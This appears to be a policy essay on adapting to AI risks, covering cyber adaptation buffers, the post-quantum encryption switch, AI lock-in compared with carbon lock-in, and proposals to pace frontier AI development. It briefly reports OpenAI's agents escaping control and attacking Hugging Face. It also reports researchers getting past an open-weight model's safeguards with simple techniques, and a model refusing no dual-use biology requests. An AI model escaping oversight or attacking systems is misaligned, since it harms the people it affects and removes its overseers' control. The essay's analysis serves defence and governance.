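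They describe a chain from the development of a capability to its spread, its harmful use, a first harm and the wider damage. Adaptation can break the chain in three places. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing personal emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping that someone will give away a password. The company can *avoid* some attacks by making staff names and addresses hard to find, and courts can deter others by punishing offenders. The company can *defend* itself by training employees to recognise such emails and by giving very few of them access to secret files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted beforehand among the real ones can *remedy* part of the harm, because a foreign buyer can't be sure which designs work.

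The same steps apply to an attack on a power grid. Police can track down the attackers, engineers can use AI to find and fix weak points, hospitals can keep generators, and grid operators can rehearse restarting the grid.

One reason to rely more on adaptation is that models become harder to control as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. A government that wants to keep a capability away from criminals therefore has to supervise more developers, and eventually perhaps individuals. Restrictions also block legitimate uses, since removing virology from a model to keep it from helping a terrorist make a virus also keeps it from helping students and vaccine researchers.

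In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, society has to keep repeating three steps: identify a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and check that it works. London's flood planners follow a similar cycle, but Bernardi and colleagues expect it to be harder for AI because the technology changes quickly and often causes harm less directly than CO2 or tobacco. Even with tobacco, governments took decades to act after the harm was well understood. The framework is useful for finding possible defences, but it doesn't establish whether society will have time to put them in place.

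### The length of the buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner treats what she calls an adaptation buffer as the main thing policy should protect. The buffer begins when people know that a dangerous capability is coming, usually because a frontier model has it or nearly has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

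A government can follow the frontier of AI by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Keeping a fixed capability out of reach, such as the ability to help a beginner hack a power grid, is harder because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling, so the government has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough. Controls in such a world would become both more intrusive and less effective. She would therefore restrict a capability to delay its spread, and use that time to build defences.

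The buffer ends roughly when open-weight models catch up, since a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on a general index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

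The 93-day lag slightly overstates the time defenders had to prepare for an open-weight model as good as Fable 5.1. They had 64 days, from when Fable 5.1 reached that score until Kimi's developer published the weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since then because no better open-weight model has appeared. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, so Kimi may have been unusually quick.

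The lag has been longer in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had at the time, on 70 short tasks, where it matched closed models released four months earlier. On one of AISI's simulated company networks, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap is widening again.

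It is unclear exactly when the buffer starts and ends. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case they could have warned people sooner. The end is unclear because a model that anyone may download can still be too large for a home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance reached consumer hardware within a year. That extra time gives little protection against organised criminals, who can rent or steal computing power. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

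Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Three extra months would lengthen a cyber buffer of six and a half months by almost half. That could help a team repairing software a great deal but make little difference to a team that needs eight years.

### What defenders did with one buffer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with similar abilities, came out in August, so the defenders' head start lasted about four months. The researchers, who published their analysis through Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's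 safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer and has an interest in that comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its own tests of open-weight models.

The buffer was long enough to find the 10,000 vulnerabilities, but somebody still has to write each fix, and users have to install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Attackers can learn from a published fix where to look. The paper's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 relied on the patch gap. A campaign that publishes thousands of fixes can therefore briefly help attackers too, unless updates reach users quickly.

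In late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that organisations had only months to prepare. By October, after a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, people were talking of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions a report that specialists who handle cyber incidents were strained. He reads this as a sign of the system working, because more people and money were going into repairs. That is reasonable, since a disclosure means that someone has found a flaw, which criminals may not have exploited. But the strain also suggests that AI had sped up finding flaws more than fixing them.

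### Replacing the internet's encryption

Defenders have been working on one repair since long before today's AI models existed. When someone opens a banking website, their computer and the bank's have to agree on a secret key, even if they have never communicated before. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is quick, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

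In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used public-key encryption, though nobody has yet built one that large. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers to propose quantum-resistant replacements, and in August 2024 it published its first three post-quantum standards. Experts spent much of those eight years trying to break each other's designs. In 2022 two of them broke a promising candidate called SIKE with an ordinary computer in about an hour, so a faster contest might have ended with a weak standard.

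Publishing a standard protects nobody until organisations adopt it, and the US government's target for completing most of that work was 2035. Michele Mosca, another mathematician, gave a simple test for whether such a schedule is safe. Data is at risk if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Here *x* is how long the data has to stay secret, *y* is how long it takes to switch to new encryption, and *z* is how long until someone can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and its switch will take five. If an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in twelve years, the hospital is already too late to protect some of its records. The attacker could copy new records in the fourth year of the switch and read them in the twelfth, two years before they should stop being secret.

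Until recently, people estimated *z* by following progress in quantum computing. AI can shorten it without a quantum computer by finding a mathematical shortcut. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They had also improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected systems in use.

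The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world was in the middle of changing its encryption, so AI could expose weak candidates before anyone depended on them. HAWK is a good example. Green's optimism depended on AI not eventually breaking all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI later found, separately, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They had already told the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to NIST's new standards. Eight large technology companies backed that call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). According to the 5 December statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and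 do not affect the NIST standards, which use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods. They now plan to finish their own switch to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than "several years out".

If NIST had started only when the companies found these weaknesses, and had taken as long as it did before, its first standards would have come in 2034. Defenders have something to switch to because people prepared for a different threat, which Shor had described 22 years before NIST began. That is closer to the Thames plan than to a race against an open-weight model. Defenders were also partly lucky that the flaws were in the old mathematics and not in the new. NIST had taken some precautions against flaws in the new mathematics by making one of its three standards a backup for digital signatures that uses a different kind of mathematics from the main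 one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves less than seven months to switch, about as long as the cyber buffer. Their new deadline shows they think a large organisation can switch much faster than it had planned when it has a strong reason to. They haven't done it yet, though. They also have more money and better engineers than nearly anyone who has to follow them, such as a water company that may use equipment whose maker no longer exists.

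### Faster repairs with AI

Comparing AI's pace with how long defensive work usually takes may be unfair, because AI also speeds up that work. The large software rewrites of 2026 are good evidence of this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, so the rate was nearly 50,000 lines a day.

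GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

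These rewrites matter for security because both produced code in Rust, a language that rules out most mistakes in how a program uses memory. Microsoft once traced about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year to such mistakes. Companies have known for years that moving old software to a safer language would remove many flaws, but rewriting it usually cost too much. If a rewrite now takes weeks, defenders could get rid of whole classes of flaws within one buffer instead of fixing them one at a time.

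| Defence | Time needed | Compared with a buffer of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting Bun with AI | 11 days | About a twentieth |
| Rewriting GitHub's agent software with AI | 3.5 months | About half |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's switch to new encryption, as planned | Up to 7 months | About the same |
| First Covid-19 vaccines, from published genome to approval | 11 months | 1.7 times as long |
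| First post-quantum standards | Nearly 8 years | 14 times as long |
| Thames Barrier, from flood to completion | 29 years | 54 times as long |

But both rewrites, like coding at Anthropic, had automatic tests and no regulator to satisfy, and Anthropic owns Bun. Neither project shows that AI can speed up the later steps, which take most of the time in many organisations. Suppose the maker of a hospital scanner needs two months to write a security fix, four to test it for patient safety and six to get hospitals to install it. If AI cut the writing to a day, the total would fall from twelve months to about ten, still longer than the buffer. To save more time, the maker would have to shorten testing and installation, for example by agreeing with regulators beforehand which fixes need only a quick check.

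Defenders have the advantage of using the best models first. Toner thinks this advantage can help to some extent but would not rely on it alone, because much of what makes a society resilient has little to do with AI. For cybersecurity, she lists measures such as training the people who run critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack.

### Harms that come too soon for adaptation

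Adaptation works best against harms that happen often and that people can survive, such as fraud, fake videos and ordinary hacking. Banks, schools and software companies learn from each wave what to change, and a defence that stops only 80% of attempts still prevents most of the damage. If job losses depend on the slow spread of AI into firms, there may also be time to retrain workers and improve unemployment benefits.

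A deliberately started pandemic could do enormous damage before anyone learned from it, so defenders have to be ready before the first attempt. Toner suggests measures that would help against almost any pathogen: monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment, checks on orders of synthetic DNA, and vaccines that work against many viruses at once. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help beginners create known biological threats. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology as well as cyber tasks. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, it refused none of the requests involving biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Governments should therefore plan biological defences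 as the Thames planners plan the barrier, using the time they take to build to decide when to start.

Adaptation can't protect secrets that have already been stolen. If a spy copied a company's encrypted files in 2025 and learns to read them in 2028, switching to new encryption in 2027 won't help. The company can only limit the consequences, for example by changing the passwords that the files contain.

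Adaptation may also fail if AI advances so fast that several dangers arrive together. Toner writes that if people had to face new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances." Society might manage each danger on its own, but the same ministries and engineers would have to deal with all of them.

Toner leaves the danger of AI systems taking control out of her argument, because people have long experience of powerful tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. This danger might also come without a buffer, which exists because the public gets a capability later than its developer does. An AI system could escape control inside the developer's own laboratory, as OpenAI's agents briefly did in July. Bernardi and colleagues list removing harmful AI systems from positions of power as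 one remedy, but this assumes that people still have enough power to remove them. For these harms, governments and companies have to rely mainly on mitigation, which means limiting what developers build or how quickly they build it.

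## How long power plants and AI deployments bind their users

A limit on building something prevents more harm the longer people would have used it. A company that opens a coal plant in 2026 will probably want to run it into the 2060s. A hospital that adopts an AI model in 2026 may lose access to it in 2027, when the supplier retires it. Mistakes with an individual AI model are therefore easier to undo, but an organisation that changes its model every year can still become less able to work without one.

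### Three kinds of carbon lock-in

In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) asked why economies kept burning fossil fuels when cleaner technology often seemed to cost no more. He argued that technologies and institutions had developed together around fossil fuels and jointly kept alternatives out, a condition he called carbon lock-in. A technology that gets ahead tends to stay ahead because its makers spread their fixed costs over more sales and learn from practice, buyers come to trust it, and other products start to depend on it.

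The petrol car is one of Unruh's main examples of carbon lock-in. In 1885 it looked less promising than steam or electric cars because it was noisier, dirtier and more dangerous. Cheap petrol and some lucky events gave it a lead, and filling stations, mechanics' schools, motoring clubs and a powerful road-building lobby followed. Unruh considered carbon lock-in persistent but not permanent, whereas AI might let a government enforce its rule forever.

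In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016) distinguish three kinds of lock-in. Physical lock-in comes from long-lived infrastructure such as power plants, pipelines and street layouts. Institutional lock-in comes from laws, subsidies and organisations. It is usually deliberate, because companies that gain from a rule spend part of the gains defending it. Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms, such as driving to work. Each kind strengthens the others. For example, people in a suburb without buses buy cars and then vote for roads.

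Lock-in can also protect a good policy. German subsidies for renewable power created an industry that lobbied to keep them. When the older power companies failed to get the subsidies repealed, investors became more confident and the renewable industry grew faster.

### Committed emissions

Physical lock-in is the easiest kind to measure. Committed emissions are the CO2 that existing equipment will release if its owners run it as usual until the end of its expected life:

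committed emissions = sum over all equipment of (yearly emissions × remaining years)

A new 1,000-megawatt coal plant running at an average of 55% of capacity would generate about 4.8 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it would emit 4.3 million tonnes a year, or about 173 million tonnes over 40 years. Six such plants would emit roughly a billion tonnes over that period, which matches Seto and colleagues' rule of thumb. It would take about twelve gas plants to emit the same amount.

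In 2010, Steven Davis and two colleagues estimated that the world's existing power plants, vehicles, factories and buildings would emit 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their remaining lifetimes, nearly half of it from power plants. In 2019, Dan Tong, Davis and others put the figure at 658 billion tonnes, plus 188 billion from power plants planned or under construction. People emitted more than 300 billion tonnes between the two estimates, so they apparently added new commitments faster than they used up old ones, although the studies' methods also differed.

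According to the IPCC's 2023 *Summary for Policymakers*, the emissions expected from existing fossil fuel equipment over its remaining life would exceed the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. Emissions from existing and planned equipment together would roughly use up the budget for an 83% chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

The gap has probably widened since. Fossil fuels and industry emitted about 260 billion tonnes from 2019 to 2025. Even if all of that had come from the equipment Tong counted, about 400 billion tonnes would still be committed, three times the 130 billion that remained in the 1.5°C budget at the start of 2026. This rough figure excludes equipment built since 2018.

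In *Rich nations new oil and gas approvals to breach 1.5°C Paris threshold*, Aris (2025) reports a more recent estimate that oil and gas extraction projects approved in 2022 and 2023 could lead to more than 24 billion tonnes of emissions. Adding this to the total for power plants and cars would count some CO2 twice, because the plants and cars burn fuel that such projects produce.

All these totals depend heavily on how long owners keep their equipment. Seto and colleagues cite a study in which the world's power plants would emit 307 billion tonnes if each lasted 40 years and 98 billion if each lasted 20. Tong's estimates ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes. At the low end, the equipment would already have emitted that full amount by now.

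Owners can also run a plant less. IET's *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation* reports that coal capacity grew by 3.5% that year while coal generation fell by 0.6%, so the average plant ran about 4% less. Committed emissions are therefore a forecast that depends on how owners behave, and a government can still change that behavior.

### Why cars are harder to displace than coal plants

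An owner who has already paid for a coal plant compares only its running costs with the full cost of a replacement. Suppose the old plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run and a clean replacement would cost $67, including construction. If the old plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a carbon price of $30 a tonne would make the two costs equal. One assessment cited by Seto and colleagues found that replacing coal plants early could require a carbon price of up to $100 a tonne.

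The same assessment found that it would take a carbon price of more than $1,000 a tonne to justify replacing petrol cars early, even though cars wear out much sooner than power plants. The price is so high because a car costs a lot for each tonne of CO2 it emits. If replacing one early costs an extra $2,500 a year and avoids two tonnes of CO2 a year, the carbon price has to reach $1,250 a tonne to cover the cost.

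Waiting for a petrol car to wear out is cheaper than replacing it early, but it helps only if the driver doesn't then buy another one. For most of the past century, drivers did buy another, and the roads, suburbs and habits built around cars became harder to change even as individual cars wore out.

### The same accounting for AI

We could do a similar calculation for AI by multiplying the yearly use of each model, chip or building by the years it has left. The table compares their lifetimes with how often a new model has recently set a record, which is once every 53 days.

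| Asset | Usual life | Record-setting models released in that time | Who decides when to retire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 year | 7 | The supplier |
| Servers with AI chips | 5 to 6 years in company accounts | 34 to 41 | The data-centre owner |
| Gas plant | 30 to 40 years | About 200 to 275 | The power company |
| Coal plant | 40 years, sometimes more than 50 | About 275 or more | The power company |

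Physical lock-in is weak for models and moderate for chips, and companies are shortening the expected lives of some hardware. In 2025 Amazon cut the write-off period for some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development.

A coal plant lasts because its owner wants to keep it, but an AI customer may have to give up a model that still works well. Anthropic guarantees only 60 days' notice before retiring a model. A hospital that needs six months to check a replacement for safety may therefore prefer an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Such a model could stay in use long after its developer had stopped correcting its faults, as old software does.

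### Suppliers, records and contracts

Companies also build software and records around a particular model. Many make their documents searchable by using a model to convert each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A different embedding model generally can't use those numbers, so when a supplier retires a model, the customers who relied on it have to process all their documents again. When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire several embedding models, it offered to pay for the reprocessing.

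Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build products on language models in mid-2025. Over the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 11% had changed supplier and 23% had changed nothing. Those that stayed with their supplier weren't necessarily locked in, since its new model may have been good enough. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on models had fallen from 50% to 25% in about a year and a half, which would be unlikely if customers were locked in.

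Governments may find it harder to switch. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Such offers let staff build their routines around a product before their agency has to decide what it is worth. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase them out. A legal fight followed, so the deadline shows only how long officials expected a switch to take.

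### Skills and attachment

Staff can lose a skill when AI does the work for them. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in four Polish clinics who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Before the clinics introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious spots, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. After they got used to the tool, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

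The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill, a better tool would not restore it. The clinics could easily switch suppliers and would still do worse whenever no tool was working. METR's trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI suggests a similar dependence, though it is evidence of reluctance rather than lost ability.

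Some people become attached to a particular model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, by the company's count, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

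The protest delayed the retirement by six months. This is good evidence that a small group was strongly attached to GPT-4o, but weak evidence that users in general resist new models, since nearly all of them moved on. The 0.1% figure somewhat understates the attachment, because people who didn't pay could no longer choose GPT-4o.

### Software that outlives its makers

Old government software shows that institutions can stay locked into a system for decades even when its hardware is easy to replace. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office identified the ten federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were about 8 to 51 years old, the oldest at the Treasury, and together cost about $337 million a year to run and maintain. Agencies had replaced the computers running some of them several times but kept programs written in languages that few young programmers learn.

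An agency deciding whether to replace an old system faces a choice like the coal plant owner's. Running the old system costs a known amount each year, while a replacement costs much more at first and may fail. The agency may no longer know why the old system treats certain cases as it does, so rewriting it could stop someone's pension.

Even serious harm may not be enough to make an organization replace a system. Britain's Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system in 1999. Faulty figures from Horizon helped convict hundreds of branch managers of crimes they had not committed. The High Court found in 2019 that the system contained bugs, yet branches were still using a version of it in 2025.

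The company that makes an AI system can also fail, but users may hardly notice if the system is still new. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot for pupils and parents, under a contract worth up to $6 million. Three months later its maker, AllHere, furloughed most of its staff for lack of money, and the district switched the chatbot off. Schools could do without Ed because they still had all the older ways of doing the same work, whereas Horizon had replaced the paper accounts that Post Office branches would have needed to go back to.

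AI may also make old software easier to replace. If one engineer and an AI can translate half a million lines of code into another language in eleven days, as happened with Bun, a government could take on rewrites that used to be impractical. It would still need people who know what the program is supposed to do.

### Gas plants for data centres

The AI models and chips in data centres are short-lived, but the power plants that supply them may run for decades. The Guardian's *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven by AI demands* reports that companies had 252 gigawatts of gas power in development in the United States at the start of 2026, about a third of it on data-centre sites. If they complete all of it, the plants will emit an estimated 12.1 billion tonnes of CO2 over their lifetimes. Planned gas plants worldwide would emit an estimated 53.2 billion tonnes, about two fifths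 of the carbon budget left for 1.5°C at the start of the year.

The American estimate works out at 48 million tonnes per gigawatt, so the 84 gigawatts of plants on data-centre sites would emit about 4 billion tonnes. They may well emit more, because data-centre owners lose money whenever expensive chips stand idle and so are likely to run their power plants almost constantly. At 85% of capacity and 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of gas power would emit about 89 million tonnes in 30 years, and 84 gigawatts would emit 7.5 billion.

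Both figures cover plants that companies may never finish, and neither accounts for the electricity the plants would replace. A gas plant lowers emissions if it replaces a coal plant but raises them if it is built instead of wind and solar power. The on-site figure also excludes the demand AI adds to the public grid. Milton reports in *Global Carbon Budget suggests limiting warming to 1.5C is now 'beyond reach'* that Pep Canadell of the Global Carbon Project named data centres among the reasons for higher energy demand in 2025.

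More demand for electricity doesn't have to mean more CO2. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions from power generation fell by 0.9% that year, although emissions from fossil fuels and industry as a whole rose by 0.7%. Clean electricity had grown fast enough to cover the extra demand. But companies choose gas for data centres partly because they can get it running quickly, and an AI company that expects its models to be out of date within months will pay a lot to save a year. Its hurry can therefore lead to a long commitment to gas.

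If the AI company leaves after ten years, somebody else has to pay for the plant or find another use for its power. Ohio's regulators reduced this risk in 2025 by approving a rule that requires the utility AEP Ohio's new large data centre customers to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule protects other customers for less than half of a 30-year plant's life and gives nobody a reason to close the plant afterwards.

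### Does rapid replacement prevent lock-in?

There is a good argument that frequent replacement makes faults in a particular AI model easier to correct than faults in a power plant. If this year's model gives bad advice about medicines, the supplier can correct the next one, and most customers will have it within a year or so. The owner of a badly designed coal plant has no such opportunity. Frequent replacement also lets regulators apply new rules to new models without asking anyone to scrap equipment early.

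The argument fails if every available model has the same fault. Developers use similar data and training methods, so a hospital that changes suppliers may get a model that makes the same mistakes. The argument also leaves out what the hospital would lose by having no model at all.

A hypothetical insurance office handles 1,000 claims a day. In its first year with AI, it needs three months to change suppliers, but its 50 clerks can still do all the work by hand if the system fails. Five years later, it can change suppliers in a day, but only five clerks remain, and they can handle 100 claims a day. Lock-in has fallen sharply by the usual measure, the time needed to change suppliers, but the office would now fall behind by 900 claims a day during a failure that affected all suppliers.

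Easier switching between AI companies may cause some of customers' dependence on AI. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to other software, and OpenAI adopted it a few months later. A customer that uses it has less reason to fear depending on one company, and so less reason to keep a way of working without AI. Unruh describes the same pattern with older standards. Manufacturers have kept the QWERTY keyboard layout through many changes of machine, from typewriters to phones.

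Depending on a technology can be reasonable. Few hospitals could work without electricity, and they rightly prepare for power cuts by buying generators rather than training staff to work without power. But a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, whereas a backup AI model may share the main model's faults, and the staff who could have noticed them may have left. The case for keeping some human skill is therefore strongest where errors are hard to spot.

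### Data that would measure dependence

Researchers can add up committed emissions because databases list the world's power plants with their ages, fuels and sizes. No comparable register of AI deployments exists. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, but that count doesn't show which uses they could stop.

Research on coal suggests what such a register could contain. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* predicts a retirement age for each generating unit instead of assuming that every unit retires after 40 years. It then rates each country's lock-in by the age of its plants, coal's share of its electricity and its total coal capacity. For AI, an agency could record how long its AI contracts have left to run, what share of its decisions AI makes or prepares, and how many people those decisions affect.

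It would also need two figures that have no equivalent for coal: how long it would take to change suppliers, and how much of the work staff could do, and how well, without AI. Agencies could measure both through drills, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand. Repeating the drills every year would show whether staff were becoming less able to work without AI even as changing suppliers became faster.

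Studying an interruption is a cheaper way to test how much users depend on AI than running a drill. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days in June 2026, customers had to use an older model, another supplier or their own staff. Their records from before, during and after would show how much work they delayed and how many more errors they made. Because other AI was still available, the test would mostly measure dependence on the best models, so it couldn't replace a drill in which customers work without any AI.

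Combining such figures into one score would be premature. Even carbon lock-in has no agreed measure a quarter of a century after Unruh's paper, according to *Synergistic impacts of low-carbon city pilot policy and information consumption pilot policy*. Some researchers compare emissions with the carbon that nature absorbs, while others combine indicators of technology, institutions and behaviour. With a single score, an insurance office that did well on changing suppliers and badly on working by hand could be rated average, and its managers would not learn that they needed to keep more clerks.

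## Whether the pace of AI can itself be set by policy

Keeping clerks, building defences and shortening review cycles all help society keep up with AI. Slowing AI down would also help. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. His later essays propose slowing AI to give people more time to make it safe.

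Governments can limit warming, but no law can change how fast an ice sheet responds to it. AI development has no such physical delay. A new frontier model exists because a company decided to train it and to let earlier models help with the research. If the company stops, its models stop improving at once. Models it has already released would keep spreading, so a slowdown would affect capability much sooner than diffusion.

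### The 2026 proposals

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They are asking for preparations, not for a slowdown now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the attack had already forced the company to pause its own model training.

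On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to start slowing down. Amodei argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that more capable agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn from them what could go wrong. But he argued that even an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

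On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Parekh (2026) summarises its provisions in *AI*. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or an internal training run, and evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do inside banks. Models could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

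### How much time the wait would buy

A waiting period limits how often AI can improve its successor. A 60-day wait allows at most six rounds of improvement a year and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the models become. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would still allow up to 26 rounds.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait far too short. If AI were six generations from escaping human control, he calculates, six such waits would delay the disaster by 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop instead. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

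But Häggström's sum assumes that no progress happens during a wait, and the company could continue its research with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs the company:

time lost = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model is 20% better for research, a 90-day wait delays research by 15 days and a 14-day wait delays it by about two. If the model is three times as good, the 90-day wait delays research by 60 days. The rule would therefore slow companies very little today, so it would be a poor way to get a general slowdown. It would slow them much more if AI started to improve itself rapidly, which is what Amodei wants the rule to prevent.

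Few institutions work fast enough to use the proposed 90-day wait. An outside evaluator probably does, since METR published its assessment of Anthropic's October progress on 5 November. The IPCC also gives experts about eight weeks to comment on a draft. But Congress passed no AI law in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays, which is about as long as the wait. An agency would need its powers, staff and tests before the wait began. Anthropic's June framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, required risk reports only every six months, so two or three waits could pass between reports. The November outline largely fixes this by requiring an assessment for each model. It would also let the agency extend the wait substantially, which it would have to do if testing a model took longer than 90 days.

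### Objections and replies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that testing and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can afford but the makers of many small custom models can't. Applying the law only to frontier companies would address most of this objection. Safety advocates also reply that small, downloadable models can be dangerous. The two replies are hard to combine, because covering small models would impose the costs Sacks warns about.

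His suspicion has some basis in an earlier industry proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework described the pre-emption of other laws in far more detail than the tests and thresholds it relied on. Amodei's outline would let US states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. These are good safeguards against capture, provided Congress keeps them.

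According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks also asks why AI companies need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic has shown that they don't, but its wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require, which shows how little a company will do alone. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

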